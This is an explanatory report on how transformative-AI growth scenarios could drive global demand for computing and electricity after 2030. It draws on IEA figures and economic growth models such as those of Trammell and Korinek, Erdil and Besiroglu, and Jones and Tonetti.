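# Transformative AI growth scenarios and the demand for computing and electricity after 2030

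## From economic growth to electricity: the question and the terms

Artificial intelligence runs on specialised chips, which companies install by the thousand in data centres, buildings full of servers and the power and cooling equipment they need. Data centres of every kind used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2025, and the part used for AI is growing quickly. The people who plan power stations and transmission lines have to think decades ahead, so they want to know how much electricity AI will need in the 2030s and 2040s.

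Forecasts become sparse after 2030, the period that question concerns. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body with 32 member countries, publishes some of the most detailed ones. Its *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026) estimates electricity use by multiplying industry projections of server shipments by the power each server draws, then adding cooling and other overheads. Those industry projections extend only about five years ahead, and there is little shipment data to use beyond that. The agency calls its 2035 figures exploratory. Its highest case exceeds its lowest by about a fifth in 2030 and by about three-quarters in 2035.

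The wider range still leaves out the possibility that AI speeds up the whole economy, and a much richer world could buy far more computing. The IEA studied faster growth separately from its main scenarios. It used estimates from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, in which AI raises world output in 2035 by 1.3% to 3.8% above its normal path. Some economists and AI researchers take seriously a scenario in which output grows by 30% every year. At that rate, output would be 3.8% above its normal path after about two months.

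### Transformative AI and explosive growth

Transformative AI means AI that changes the economy on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, usually by automating most human work. The definition depends only on the technology's effects, not on how it works or whether it resembles a human mind.

Explosive growth means that gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world produces in a year, grows by 30% a year or more. GWP has grown by an average of 3.3% a year since 2000, according to the IEA, so explosive growth is roughly ten times the recent rate. The world economy doubles in about 21 years at 3.3% and in a little over two and a half years at 30%. After a decade of 30% growth, it is nearly fourteen times its starting size.

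AI could be transformative without making growth explosive. Machines might take over most of the work that people do now, but growth might still fall well short of 30% if something scarce that machines could not make limited production.

Published estimates of how far AI will raise growth vary widely. Among those the IEA collects, the economist Daron Acemoglu puts the gain at 0.92% to 1.6% of GDP in total over ten years. Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh describe a scenario in which artificial general intelligence (AI that can do the full range of human mental work) arrives and growth reaches 18% a year. Few people would hesitate to call that transformative, though it is below the 30% line.

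### Four links between growth and power

Estimating the number of power stations from an economic growth rate takes four steps, and a strong claim about electricity after 2030 is justified only if all four hold.

AI's demand for electricity depends partly on whether AI raises world output, by how much, and how soon. It also depends on the fraction of output spent on compute, which here means both the amount of calculation available to train and run AI systems and the hardware that provides it. That fraction could rise a great deal or hardly at all. The electricity needed for each unit of compute falls as engineers design better chips. Meeting the demand also requires building generators, lines and transformers. The IEA reports waits of five to ten years for a grid connection in many places, whereas the AI industry replaces its leading chips every year or two.

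Electricity supply also affects growth. If AI raises output by doing work, and that work takes compute, then chips without electricity contribute nothing, and the growth that was supposed to pay for more chips doesn't happen. A forecaster who derives demand from growth and only then asks whether the grid could meet it has the causation partly wrong. The feedback can also speed up growth, since more output pays for more compute, which produces more output. Most arguments for explosive growth rely on some version of this feedback.

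AI uses electricity directly in data centres, but it could also raise demand indirectly by speeding up economic growth. A faster-growing economy runs more factories, vehicles and air conditioners, and in the more dramatic scenarios it also builds and operates many robots. It is hard to estimate from past experience how much energy this would add. World energy demand has grown by 1.9% a year since 2000, well below the growth of GDP, partly because rich countries have shifted towards services. That pattern might not hold in an economy that grew by multiplying its machines.

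### Gigawatts, terawatt-hours and present demand

Companies announce the size of data centres in gigawatts, while energy statistics mostly use terawatt-hours. A gigawatt (GW) is a unit of power, the rate at which equipment uses electricity. A terawatt-hour (TWh) is a unit of energy, the total amount used over a period. A year has 8,760 hours, so equipment drawing one gigawatt all year uses 8.76 TWh.

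Data centres do not run flat out. A server draws some power when idle and more as it works, and few servers work at their limit day and night. The IEA puts the world's installed data-centre capacity in 2025 at 114 GW, including cooling and other support equipment, and the capacity factor at 48%. The capacity factor is the average draw as a share of the full rating. The conversion is then:

$$114\ \text{GW} \times 8.76 \times 0.48 \approx 480\ \text{TWh}$$

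The agency's figure for the year is 485 TWh, and the small difference comes from rounding. Leaving out the 0.48 would make the energy estimate about twice as high. This factor varies a little by type of site, from 45% for data centres that ordinary businesses run themselves to 52% for the very large ones owned by the biggest cloud companies.

Those 485 TWh were 17% more than in 2024. The world generated 32,402 TWh of electricity in 2025, according to the IEA's *World Energy Outlook 2026*, as reported in Hindustan Times' *IEA says solar could beat coal by 2035* (2026), so data centres took about 1.5% of generation. Their share of consumption is slightly higher, because power stations use some of the electricity they generate and power lines lose some. The United States and China together accounted for 70% of data centres' electricity use.

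Most of this electricity still goes to ordinary internet services and business computing. The IEA expects consumption at AI-focused data centres to more than triple by 2030, to about 465 TWh, which implies that they used at most about 155 TWh in 2025, under a third of the total. But their consumption grew by 50% that year, which suggests that they already accounted for most of the increase in data-centre consumption, around 50 of roughly 70 TWh.

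Data centre capacity has since grown to about 120 GW across all types, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (2026), which also draws on the *World Energy Outlook 2026*. In that outlook, the IEA uses satellite images to track construction at 93 purpose-built AI sites. Asianet Newsable (2026) reports that these sites had a capacity of 17 GW in September 2026, ten times the level two years earlier, and will have about 50 GW when construction is complete. The 17 GW is the IEA's estimate of how much power the sites could draw. Their actual consumption is presumably lower, and few operators publish it.

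### From compute to power

The link between compute and electricity comes down to one identity. Performance per watt is the number of calculations per second that a chip delivers for each watt it draws. Power is compute divided by performance per watt, and the same relation holds for growth:

$$\text{growth factor of power} = \frac{\text{growth factor of compute}}{\text{growth factor of performance per watt}}$$

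A growth factor is simply the number by which a quantity multiplies in a year, so growth of 35% is a factor of 1.35.

The IEA estimates that the performance per watt of leading AI chips has improved by roughly 30% to 40% a year over the past decade. If compute triples in a year and efficiency improves by 35%, power rises by a factor of 3 ÷ 1.35, or about 2.2. Across the full efficiency range, the factor varies only from 2.1 to 2.3. The growth of compute matters much more. If compute doubles instead of tripling, power rises by about 48%, which is close to the growth at AI-focused data centres in 2025. If compute grows by 35%, power does not grow.

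The match with 2025 is encouraging but loose evidence. The 35% figure is for the best new chips, while electricity use depends on the average chip in service, and a data centre full of three-year-old hardware improves only as its owner replaces it. This difference matters little when the installed stock is growing very fast, because most of it is new, but it matters more when growth slows.

The identity also assumes that utilisation and overheads stay constant. In 2025 data centres used 1.38 units of electricity for every unit that reached the computing equipment, with the extra 0.38 going mostly to cooling and power supply losses. Better buildings can lower the 1.38 towards 1, a one-time saving of at most 28%.

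Software improvements keep reducing the number of calculations needed to get the same answer, and the savings have been very large. Performance per watt does not include these savings because it measures how many calculations hardware can do with a given amount of energy. The savings affect demand for compute, which can fall because each answer takes fewer calculations or rise because people ask more questions.

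### Why the present trend cannot simply continue

If the power used by AI-focused data centres kept multiplying by 2.2 each year, as it has in recent years, their electricity use would go from about 155 TWh a year to more than the whole world generated in 2025 in under seven years. Growth will have to slow before then. Slow construction of power plants could be one cause, but money would limit growth even if electricity were plentiful.

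Compute has grown so fast in large part because spending on it has grown much faster than the economy. The largest cloud companies and their newer rivals have announced capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets, here mostly data centres and the chips inside them) of $715 billion for 2026, which the IEA puts at 75% more than the year before. That is about 0.6% of a world economy of roughly $120 trillion. If the spending kept growing at 75% a year while the economy grew at its usual pace, it would equal the world's entire output in about ten years. Spending cannot reach that level, because the world must also produce food and other necessities, and the practical limit is far lower.

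Explosive growth would only delay the point at which spending equals world output. If output grew 30% a year, the same 75% annual growth in spending would reach that point in about seventeen years.

A single company can get round this limit for a while by borrowing. The 2026 plans will absorb almost all the cash that these companies generate, and the companies have begun to borrow heavily. A country can likewise import chips on credit. But the world as a whole has no outside lender. Every dollar borrowed to build a data centre is a claim on output that somebody else has chosen not to use, so total spending on data centres cannot exceed what the world produces. Building data centres counts as output, so a boom raises measured GWP somewhat, but this does not remove the limit.

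The spending limit matters for electricity because spending on data centres translates fairly directly into power capacity. According to the IEA, an advanced AI data centre costs $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt of capacity, including chips, so a trillion dollars buys 20 to 25 GW. Better chips do more calculation per kilowatt, but as long as the price per kilowatt of data centre stays the same, the same spending buys the same power capacity.

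One way demand for power can then keep growing is for the share of output spent on compute to rise. That share has a lot of room to grow, and going from 0.6% to 6% would multiply yearly hardware purchases by ten even if the economy grew no faster than it does today. But a rise in the share, however large, gives only a one-time boost. Installed capacity would keep growing for a few years after the share levelled off, because the machines last several years, and then new purchases would mostly replace old machines.

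After that, electricity for computing could grow only as fast as the economy, apart from the effect of changes in the cost of a kilowatt. At 3.3% growth, demand would double about every 21 years, which is slow enough for utilities to plan around. At 30%, it would double in under three years, which is less time than many power projects now wait for a grid connection.

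## Growth theory: AI as labour that can be manufactured

People can build more machines much faster than they can raise and train more workers. Models of long-run growth depend heavily on this difference, and arguments for explosive growth begin by asking what would happen if it disappeared. The usual starting point is an equation for output:

$$Y = A\,K^{a}\,L^{1-a}$$

In the production function $Y = AK^aL^{1-a}$, $Y$ is what an economy produces in a year, $K$ is its capital (machines, buildings and computers), and $L$ is its labour. $A$ is the level of technology, which covers whatever lets the same machines and workers produce more. The exponent $a$ equals the share of income that goes to owners of capital, about a third. Doubling both capital and labour doubles output, but doubling capital alone raises it by only 26%, because the same workers have twice as much equipment to run.

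Capital grows when investment exceeds wear. If $s$ is the savings rate (the fraction of output that people invest) and $d$ is depreciation (the fraction of capital that wears out each year), capital grows at the rate

$$g_K = s\,\frac{Y}{K} - d$$

If capital accumulates while the number of workers stays the same, output per unit of capital ($Y/K$) falls, and growth falls with it. For example, an economy with output of 100 a year, capital worth 300, a savings rate of 25% and depreciation of 5% invests 25 and loses 15 to wear. Its capital grows by 3.3% that year and its output by about 1.1%. The gains shrink every year after that, and growth stops when capital is worth five times annual output. By then output has reached only 129. Any further growth has to come from more people or better technology.

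### Machines that do the work of people

Suppose AI and robots can do everything that workers do. Some capital still consists of ordinary equipment, and the rest now supplies labour. If owners keep the two in a constant proportion, the labour that machines supply rises in step with capital, so that $L = cK$ for some constant $c$. Putting this into the first equation gives

$$Y = A\,K^{a}\,(cK)^{1-a} = A\,c^{1-a}\,K$$

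The two exponents add up to one, so output is now proportional to capital. Labour has become an accumulable input, one that people can increase by investing output. Economists fold the constant into $A$ and write $Y = AK$, where $A$ now means the output that a unit of capital yields in a year. The growth rate becomes

$$g = sA - d$$

and nothing on the right-hand side shrinks as capital accumulates.

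At the same savings and depreciation rates, if a unit of the new capital, working without people, yields a third of its value each year, the economy grows by 3.3% a year. This rate is unremarkable, but it continues indefinitely with no new workers and no inventions. Growth of 30% requires $A = 1.4$, so capital must produce its own value in under nine months. Full automation therefore makes growth last, but its speed depends on how cheaply machines can do the work. In the equation above, $A$ rises with the two-thirds power of the labour that a unit of capital supplies. Machine workers that cost an eighth as much would therefore raise $A$ fourfold, from a third to 1.33, and growth from 3.3% to 28%.

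This argument is central to *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek's 2023 review of the economic literature, revised in 2025. They add that once labour no longer limits output, companies gain most by making machines more productive. $A$ then rises too, and the growth rate itself climbs. For example, the number of robots might double in one year and triple in the next. People might respond to fast growth by saving less, but Trammell and Korinek find that, under standard assumptions about how people trade present against future spending, saving cannot fall quickly enough to cancel the acceleration.

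Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, put prices on the argument. In their model people invest in both AI workers and ordinary capital, and technology stays constant. They find that growth exceeds 30% if the cost of an AI system that does one worker's job is below a threshold:

$$\bar{c} \le s^{10/7} \times \$150{,}000$$

At a savings rate of 20%, which is ordinary for a Western country, the threshold is about $15,000. The paper calculates the actual cost from an estimate that the human brain performs about $10^{15}$ operations per second, or roughly $3 \times 10^{22}$ a year. When the paper was written, a dollar of AI hardware performed about $2 \times 10^{18}$ operations a year. Dividing the brain's yearly operations by that figure gives a cost of $15,000, almost exactly the threshold.

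That leaves no margin for error, and the brain estimate is very uncertain. Restrepo's *We Won't be Missed* (2025) uses a range of $10^{16}$ to $10^{18}$ operations per second. At the bottom of that range, an AI worker costs $150,000, and the economy would have to invest its entire output to reach 30% growth. With 20% savings, it would grow by about 6%. The model also assumes that depreciation is far below 30% a year, which is generous for AI chips that owners replace after several years. However, Erdil and Besiroglu hold hardware prices constant, though they have fallen for decades. If prices keep falling, a tenfold error in the brain estimate would affect when AI workers become cheap enough much more than whether they do.

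### When machines also do the research

So far technology has been a given. In a widely used model by the economist Charles Jones, it comes from researchers:

$$g_A \propto A^{-\beta} L^{\lambda}$$

Here $g_A$ is the growth rate of technology and $L$ is the number of researchers. The exponent $\beta$ measures how much harder ideas become to find as technology advances. The exponent $\lambda$ is below one because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The ratio $\lambda/\beta$ is the return to research, the percentage by which technology ends up higher for each 1% increase in research effort. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated this return at about a third for the US economy. With that return, ten times as many researchers would eventually make technology a little more than twice as advanced as it would otherwise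 be.

Suppose machines take over research while production still needs people. Each 1% improvement in technology then raises output by 1%, which pays for 1% more machine researchers. Their extra work speeds up discovery by $\lambda$%, but discovery has also become $\beta$% harder, so growth accelerates only if $\lambda$ is greater than $\beta$. With a return to research ($\lambda/\beta$) of a third, $\lambda$ is far below $\beta$. Trammell and Korinek calculate that automating research alone would raise long-run growth in output per person from a third of the population growth rate to half of it. If population grew by 1% a year, that would be a rise from 0.33% to 0.5% a year.

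The transition could still be dramatic. Trammell and Korinek estimate that if AI software matched the brain's efficiency, the Nvidia chips installed by early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers. That capacity has doubled about every ten months for six years. The economy-wide return to research may also understate what machines could achieve. Past expansions of research drew in less able people, and correcting for this raises the estimated return to about three-fifths. AI could avoid this problem because developers can copy their best AI researcher as often as they like. The return also appears to be higher in some fields, at about five in semiconductors and above one in AI software. But some experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones, however many researchers there are, and researchers may depend on information that only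 real economic activity produces.

The condition becomes much easier to meet when machines do both jobs. A 1% increase in capital then raises output by $a$% directly, and eventually by a further $\lambda/\beta$% through better technology. If the two add up to more than 1%, reinvesting the extra output raises capital by more than 1% again, and growth accelerates:

$$a + \frac{\lambda}{\beta} > 1$$

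Trammell and Korinek derive this condition, as do Erdil and Besiroglu. With $\lambda/\beta = 0.32$, it holds whenever $a$ is above 0.68, so growth can accelerate even if capital faces substantial diminishing returns in production. Erdil and Besiroglu consider this a relatively strong argument because growth models of this kind adequately explain both recent and distant economic history. But they put the odds of widespread automation and explosive growth by 2100 at only about even. Regulation might prevent it, a scarce input might limit production, and the models have never been tested on data from an economy like the one they describe.

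### How sensitive is the result?

Critics object that the result depends too heavily on the exact value of the exponent on capital. *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), a Foundation for American Innovation think-tank post replying to Erdil and Besiroglu, makes this objection. Growth eventually fades if the exponent is slightly below one, but output goes to infinity if it is slightly above one. Economists cannot measure the exponent precisely enough to tell these cases apart, so a forecast that depends on it seems worthless.

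The mathematics is right, but "eventually" can mean a very long time. The table gives the annual growth rate of capital in an economy that starts at 30% growth, for several values of the exponent on everything that investment can increase. It uses the savings and depreciation rates above and assumes no further technical progress.

| Exponent | At the start | After capital has grown tenfold | After capital has grown a thousandfold |
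|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 30% | 34% | 44% |
| 1.00 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 0.95 | 30% | 26% | 20% |
| 0.68 | 30% | 12% | Growth has stopped |

With an exponent of 0.95, the thousandfold increase takes about 28 years, and growth is still 20% a year when it ends. The difference between 0.95 and 1.05 hardly matters for planning power stations, even though growth eventually stagnates at 0.95 and becomes infinite at 1.05. An exponent far below 1 matters a great deal, because at 0.68, with no technical progress to make up the difference, growth falls to 12% by the time capital has grown tenfold.

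Trammell and Korinek reach a similar conclusion by adding land, which is in fixed supply. When land's share of income is 5%, capital's exponent is 0.95, and long-run growth equals the rate of technical progress divided by 0.05. Technical progress of 1% a year then gives growth of 20% a year, compared with 1.5% when capital's share is a third. Growth still settles at a steady rate instead of accelerating indefinitely.

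Part of the objection still holds. The 0.32 estimate comes from an economy where people do the research. The Foundation for American Innovation post predicts that the value will fall towards zero when an enormous number of AI researchers work at once, though nobody has data on research at that scale. If it did fall towards zero, technology would no longer make up for diminishing returns in production, and much would depend on whether the exponent was closer to 0.95 or 0.68.

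The post also argues that output needs consumers, and that profits would soon collapse in an economy that spent all its income on more machines. Trammell and Korinek describe a case in which machines build machines without human help, but making consumer goods still takes human labour. If capital grows by 30% a year and consumer goods keep the one-third exponent on capital, consumption grows by about 10%. The case depends on a special form of the equation, so it shows only what is possible, but it suggests that the stock of machines, which determines electricity use, could grow much faster than living standards.

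### Is the feedback strong enough today?

This kind of feedback should appear first in AI research, because AI systems already write much of the code used to develop their successors. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate how strong this feedback is and ask whether AI progress would keep accelerating if the supply of human researchers and chips stopped growing.

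Their estimate uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines results from many AI tests. Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the computation needed to train a model to a given ability. They estimate that doubling this efficiency raises the score by about 4.5 points. They put the return to AI research at one, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. A return of one means that after efficiency doubles, keeping up the same pace takes twice as much research effort. More capable models must supply the extra effort. For a 4.5-point gain to double research effort, each point must raise research productivity by about 15%.

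AI appears so far to have raised productivity by about 9% for each point that the best models gained. This estimate comes from a survey in which Anthropic engineers said AI had made them four times as productive, over a period when Anthropic's best models gained 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Even at 9% per point, doubling algorithmic efficiency brings only about 48% more research effort, so progress slows unless people add more chips or researchers. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback does not yet sustain itself, though it seems to be getting stronger.

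I would put less weight on that conclusion than on the method.

The conclusion is less certain than the two percentages suggest. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, but they also list a 2026 estimate that it grows tenfold. Using that estimate and changing nothing else lowers the required gain from 15% to about 7%, below the observed 9%. The comparison is crude, since research inputs have probably been growing faster too. Two of the paper's authors work at METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities. In a note published by METR (2026), they call the calibration "very loose" and say that they cannot rule out a substantial acceleration.

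Even a real acceleration might be confined to AI research. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow skills that improve algorithms from the broad ones that raise economic output. AI may advance fastest on tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as programming and mathematics, and much more slowly on other work. Because this software loop runs on a fixed stock of chips, it could on its own make AI far more capable without using more electricity.

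The loops that would raise electricity demand involve money, since output has to pay for the extra chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek, 2026) gives a general method for combining such loops, which Cunningham and colleagues adopt. The method uses a matrix in which each entry is the percentage by which one input accumulates faster when another is 1% larger. Growth accelerates when the matrix's dominant eigenvalue, which measures how strongly the whole network amplifies an increase, is greater than one. Several loops can therefore accelerate growth together even if each is too weak to do so alone.

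Cunningham and colleagues do not estimate the money loops, but their figures allow a rough calculation. The software loop has a strength of about 0.56, so the other loops must supply 0.44 to bring the total to 1. The loop through training chips could supply all of that if each index point raised the money available for compute by about 7%. An increase that large looks very unlikely for the whole economy. In a survey they cite, more than 5,000 executives expected AI to raise their firms' output by an average of 0.8% over three years. It is more plausible for the AI companies themselves, whose revenue has roughly tripled each year. But investors still pay for much of these companies' computing, so the loop depends on investors continuing to expect large profits.

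### What growth theory implies for compute

Restrepo's chapter in a National Bureau of Economic Research volume links growth to compute most directly. He assumes that AI can do all valuable work, given enough compute, and that the compute supply keeps growing. He separates bottleneck work, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which need not. Producing energy and delivering goods are probably bottlenecks, while the arts and hospitality may be supplementary.

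If people alone did some of the bottleneck work, their limited number would hold back everything else, so computers eventually take on all of it. Output is then proportional to compute plus human labour, with labour measured by the compute needed to replace it. Because compute can keep growing while human labour is limited, output eventually grows at the same rate as compute, and nearly all income goes to the owners of compute. People still earn wages, but a wage can never exceed the cost of the compute that would do the same job.

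In Restrepo's model, the growth of compute also sets the pace of scientific progress once AI does the research. This can sustain growth even while the population shrinks, but it never produces runaway growth. Trammell and Korinek do get runaway growth from full automation, because in their models output is reinvested in more machines, whereas Restrepo takes the growth of compute as given. His result describes how the economy would respond to a given supply of compute, but not how fast people could expand that supply.

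In an older model by the economist Robin Hanson, which Erdil and Besiroglu summarise, growth also rises, from 4.3% a year to roughly the rate at which computing capacity improves, which he put at 40%.

These results don't mean that compute must grow faster than it does now. The total computing power of the world's AI chips has been growing by a factor of about 3.3 a year, while the world economy grows by about 3.3% a year. The rates differ so much because computers still do only a small part of the world's work. In Restrepo's long run they are equal, so 30% economic growth would need compute to grow by 30% a year, far more slowly than today. The compute-driven economy would be much larger, and its owners would decide how much of their income to reinvest in chips.

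The effect on electricity depends on the efficiency of chips, which these models leave out. If efficiency keeps improving by about 35% a year, as it has recently, 30% annual growth in compute would need no extra power, but with no improvement power would grow as fast as compute. Physical work complicates the answer because Restrepo's "compute" then includes the energy that machines use to move and heat things, and motors do not improve as fast as chips. The models also give no dates. Restrepo derives what happens as time goes to infinity, and the growth equations start when machines can do the work.

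## Growth theory: scarce inputs that hold growth back

The arguments for explosive growth assume that machines can do nearly everything that production requires. If they can do only part of it, the rest of the work limits growth. A hospital with unlimited diagnostic software still needs nurses, beds and power, and beyond some point better software does not help it treat more patients. Economists call tasks that depend on each other in this way complementary. The tasks that improve slowly are bottlenecks, and their drag on the whole economy is called the Baumol effect.

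### A ceiling on output

The standard formula combines a large number of equally important tasks, numbered from 0 to 1:

$$Y = A\left(\int_0^1 x_i^{\,r}\,di\right)^{1/r}$$

Here $x_i$ is the amount of task $i$ that the economy performs, and $r$ sets how easily one task replaces another. The elasticity of substitution, $1/(1-r)$, is the percentage by which firms increase their relative use of a task when it becomes 1% cheaper than the others. When $r$ is below zero, the elasticity is below one, and no amount of one task can make up for the lack of another.

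Suppose the economy starts with one unit of every task, so that output is $A$. Machines then perform a share $b$ of the tasks in unlimited amounts, while the other tasks do not improve. A huge number raised to a negative power is almost zero, so the automated tasks drop out of the sum and the rest contribute $1-b$. Output can therefore rise at most by the factor

$$(1-b)^{1/r}$$

Workers displaced by automation can move to the remaining tasks. Each of those tasks then gets $1/(1-b)$ times as many workers, which raises the ceiling by another factor of $1/(1-b)$.

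Erdil and Besiroglu derive both versions. Their values of $r$ range from −1.2 to −0.14 and come from research on how easily machines replace workers in the US economy. A value of −0.65, near the middle of that range, corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.6. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, argue for an elasticity of 0.3, which makes $r$ about −2.33. The table gives the ceiling as a multiple of initial output.

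| Share of tasks that become unlimited | r = −0.65, workers stay put | r = −0.65, workers move | r = −2.33, workers stay put | r = −2.33, workers move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.7 | 2.5 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| 90% | 35 | 345 | 2.7 | 27 |
| 99% | 1,200 | 119,000 | 7.2 | 720 |

Jones and Tonetti have good reason to choose the lower elasticity. Most studies measure how easily firms substitute capital for labour, which includes giving machines tasks that people used to do. The formula needs the elasticity between tasks with that division of work held fixed. This must be lower than the elasticity between capital and labour, for which estimates already fall mostly between 0.3 and 0.7.

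For electricity planning, it matters how long growth can last before output reaches the ceiling. With $r$ at −0.65, workers free to move, and 30% of tasks automated, an economy growing at 30% a year would reach the ceiling in three and a half years. With 90% of tasks automated, it would take 22 years. Automating a third of the economy's work could therefore cause a short boom but could not sustain explosive growth through the 2030s and 2040s.

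### Less money for abundant work

Bottlenecks also limit how much computing people will pay for. Suppose the substitution parameter $r$ is −0.65 and AI multiplies the work done on 30% of tasks by ten, while other work stays the same. Output rises by 50%. A hundredfold increase raises it by 68%, close to the limit of 73%. The share of spending on those tasks falls from 30% to 9% with the tenfold increase and to 2% with the hundredfold increase. Customers would buy ten times as much of this work only if its price fell by a factor of about 23, and a hundred times as much only if it fell by a factor of about 850.

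The electricity bill cannot exceed that spending. If AI stayed within a fixed set of tasks, its electricity use could keep rising only while the amount of work grew faster than the energy used per unit of work fell.

Jones and Tonetti find a similar pattern in the past. The share of US private business income that goes to owners of computers and related equipment rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0%, even though chips now hold 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. The series ends before most of the current boom in AI data centres, which has pushed spending up again. The formula implies a rise followed by a fall because AI first takes over work for which people used to earn wages. In the tenfold case above, automated tasks still receive 9% of output, about fifteen times the 0.6% of world output that the largest cloud companies plan to invest in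 2026. Not all of that 9% would go to computing, but spending could still grow for many years before spending on a given set of tasks starts to shrink.

### The case for modest growth

*The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (Daron Acemoglu, 2024) estimates that AI will raise GDP by less than 2% over ten years. It gets this figure by multiplying the share of output from tasks AI will affect by the average cost saving on those tasks. For example, if AI cut costs by 15% on tasks that make up 5% of output, productivity would rise by 0.75%. The method's simplicity is useful because anyone who expects a gain ten times as large has to name the extra tasks AI will do within the decade or explain why it will save so much more on each.

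Acemoglu estimates that AI adds less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth, according to Jones and Tonetti. They also report a reply by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, who question some of his data choices and estimate 0.7 points. Even 0.7 points a year would add only about 7% to output over ten years. Under Acemoglu's estimate, the extra growth would make the world's total electricity demand reach a given level about six months sooner, though AI data centres could still use far more electricity than they do now.

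Historical growth also supports the sceptics' view. US income per person has grown by about 2% a year since 1870, a period that included electrification, antibiotics, computers and the internet, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), which summarises Charles Jones's work. Desktop computers are about 100 million times as powerful as the best machines of the early 1970s, but growth did not speed up. Jones calls the tasks that hold back the rest "weak links".

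He and Tonetti apply the ceiling formula to shares of spending. Software accounts for about 2% of GDP, so with an elasticity of 0.3, unlimited free software would raise GDP by about 1%. Unlimited cognitive work, which they put at a third of GDP, would raise it by about 19%. They assume nothing else changes, but if cognitive workers could all move into the remaining work and do it as well as the people already there, the gain would be 78%. Spread over twenty years, that would add almost three percentage points to annual growth. Accountants can't quickly become electricians, so the true gain is probably between 19% and 78%.

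Jones and Tonetti also simulate an economy in which automation produces ideas and ideas make further automation possible. Their slower case assumes that machines keep improving relative to workers by 3.6% a year, the rate across US private business since 1950. Income per person in 2060 is then only 13% above its old trend. The faster case applies the computer industry's rate of 9.5% a year to the whole economy. Growth in that case reaches 13% in 2040 in the slides for Jones's May 2026 talk *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, compared with 9.6% in the March draft of the paper. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some essential tasks.

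The faster case starts in 2020 with growth above 4%, about twice the actual US rate, so it is better read as a "what if" than as a forecast. The slower case depends on estimates of the share of tasks automated in each period, which Jones and Tonetti got by asking ChatGPT. They call this measurement "heroic". When they halve the automation rate ChatGPT gave, the minimum rate at which machines improved relative to workers drops from 3.6% a year to 0.1%. The slower case eventually reaches growth of 19% a year, but a 5% reduction in the strength of its feedback would cut that to about 9%.

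### How far automation spreads

The low estimates mostly apply to economies where AI does a limited share of the work, and the ceiling rises much faster once that share is large. With $r$ at −0.65 and workers free to move, raising the share of tasks automated from 10% to 20% lifts the ceiling by 35%, while raising it from 80% to 90% multiplies the ceiling by nearly six. If AI automated one percentage point of tasks each year, growth would be about 3% a year over the first of these ranges and 19% over the second. Very fast growth could therefore follow a decade of small gains, so Acemoglu's ten-year estimate is weak evidence about the 2040s.

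Jones accepts this logic. In his working paper, growth accelerates once machines can do the vast majority of the weak links, which he expects to take a long time. Bayesian Investor expects automation sooner and so predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040 in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog reply to Jones. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) traces most of the disagreement to how seriously each side takes weak links. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), a paper on AI and innovation, contrasts Jones's results with those of Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek, who find that runaway growth is possible despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

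Erdil and Besiroglu complain that objections to explosive growth are seldom quantified. A scarce factor may eventually limit production, but it counts against explosive growth only if it does so before growth reaches 30% a year. The paper therefore translates several objections into a share of tasks that AI cannot do and a value of $r$. In one pessimistic case, people keep doing a quarter of tasks and the elasticity is one third. Output can still rise eightfold, which amounts to growth of 30% a year if automation takes eight years, or about 7% if it takes thirty.

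A preference for human service could also limit growth. The Foundation for American Innovation post notes that cafés still pay baristas although machines can already pour coffee. Erdil and Besiroglu guess that people would insist on human workers for 5% to 10% of what they now buy. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.7, output could still grow more than a thousandfold. With Jones and Tonetti's 0.3, the 10% case allows only a 27-fold rise, or about twelve years of growth at 30% a year. The complaint about missing numbers was fairer in 2023 than it is now, since Jones and Tonetti supply them.

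Erdil and Besiroglu admit that treating automated work as unlimited exaggerates the gains. If AI added only nine times as much input as people now supply to each task, output could rise at most tenfold, even with full automation. They estimated that all the world's computing hardware at the time could run at most 100 million simulated workers. Reaching the higher ceilings in the table would take far more chips and the electricity to run them, which may itself be one of the scarce inputs.

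### Electricity as the scarce input

Vinding argues in *Some reasons not to expect a growth explosion* that if a million times as many programmers suddenly appeared, hardware production and energy would soon hold them back.

Electricity costs little relative to world output, so small changes have little effect, but that reasoning fails for large changes. At an illustrative average price of ten cents a kilowatt-hour, the 32,402 TWh that the world generated in 2025 would cost about $3.2 trillion, or 2.7% of world output. A 10% price rise would then add about 0.3% to the cost of everything else.

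Suppose everything except electricity becomes unlimited. In the ceiling formula, $1-b$ is then electricity's initial share of cost, 0.027. Idle workers can't be turned into electricity, so the version without reallocation applies. Output can rise 37-fold if the elasticity between electricity and everything else is 0.5, 4.7-fold if it is 0.3, and only 1.5-fold if it is 0.1. If the elasticity is zero, output can't rise at all, however small electricity's initial share of cost.

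The price of electricity would rise long before output reached the ceiling. If output grows by some factor while the electricity supply stays fixed, the price of electricity relative to other goods rises by that factor raised to the power of one over the elasticity. Doubling output would therefore multiply the relative price by about ten if the elasticity were 0.3, and by four if it were 0.5.

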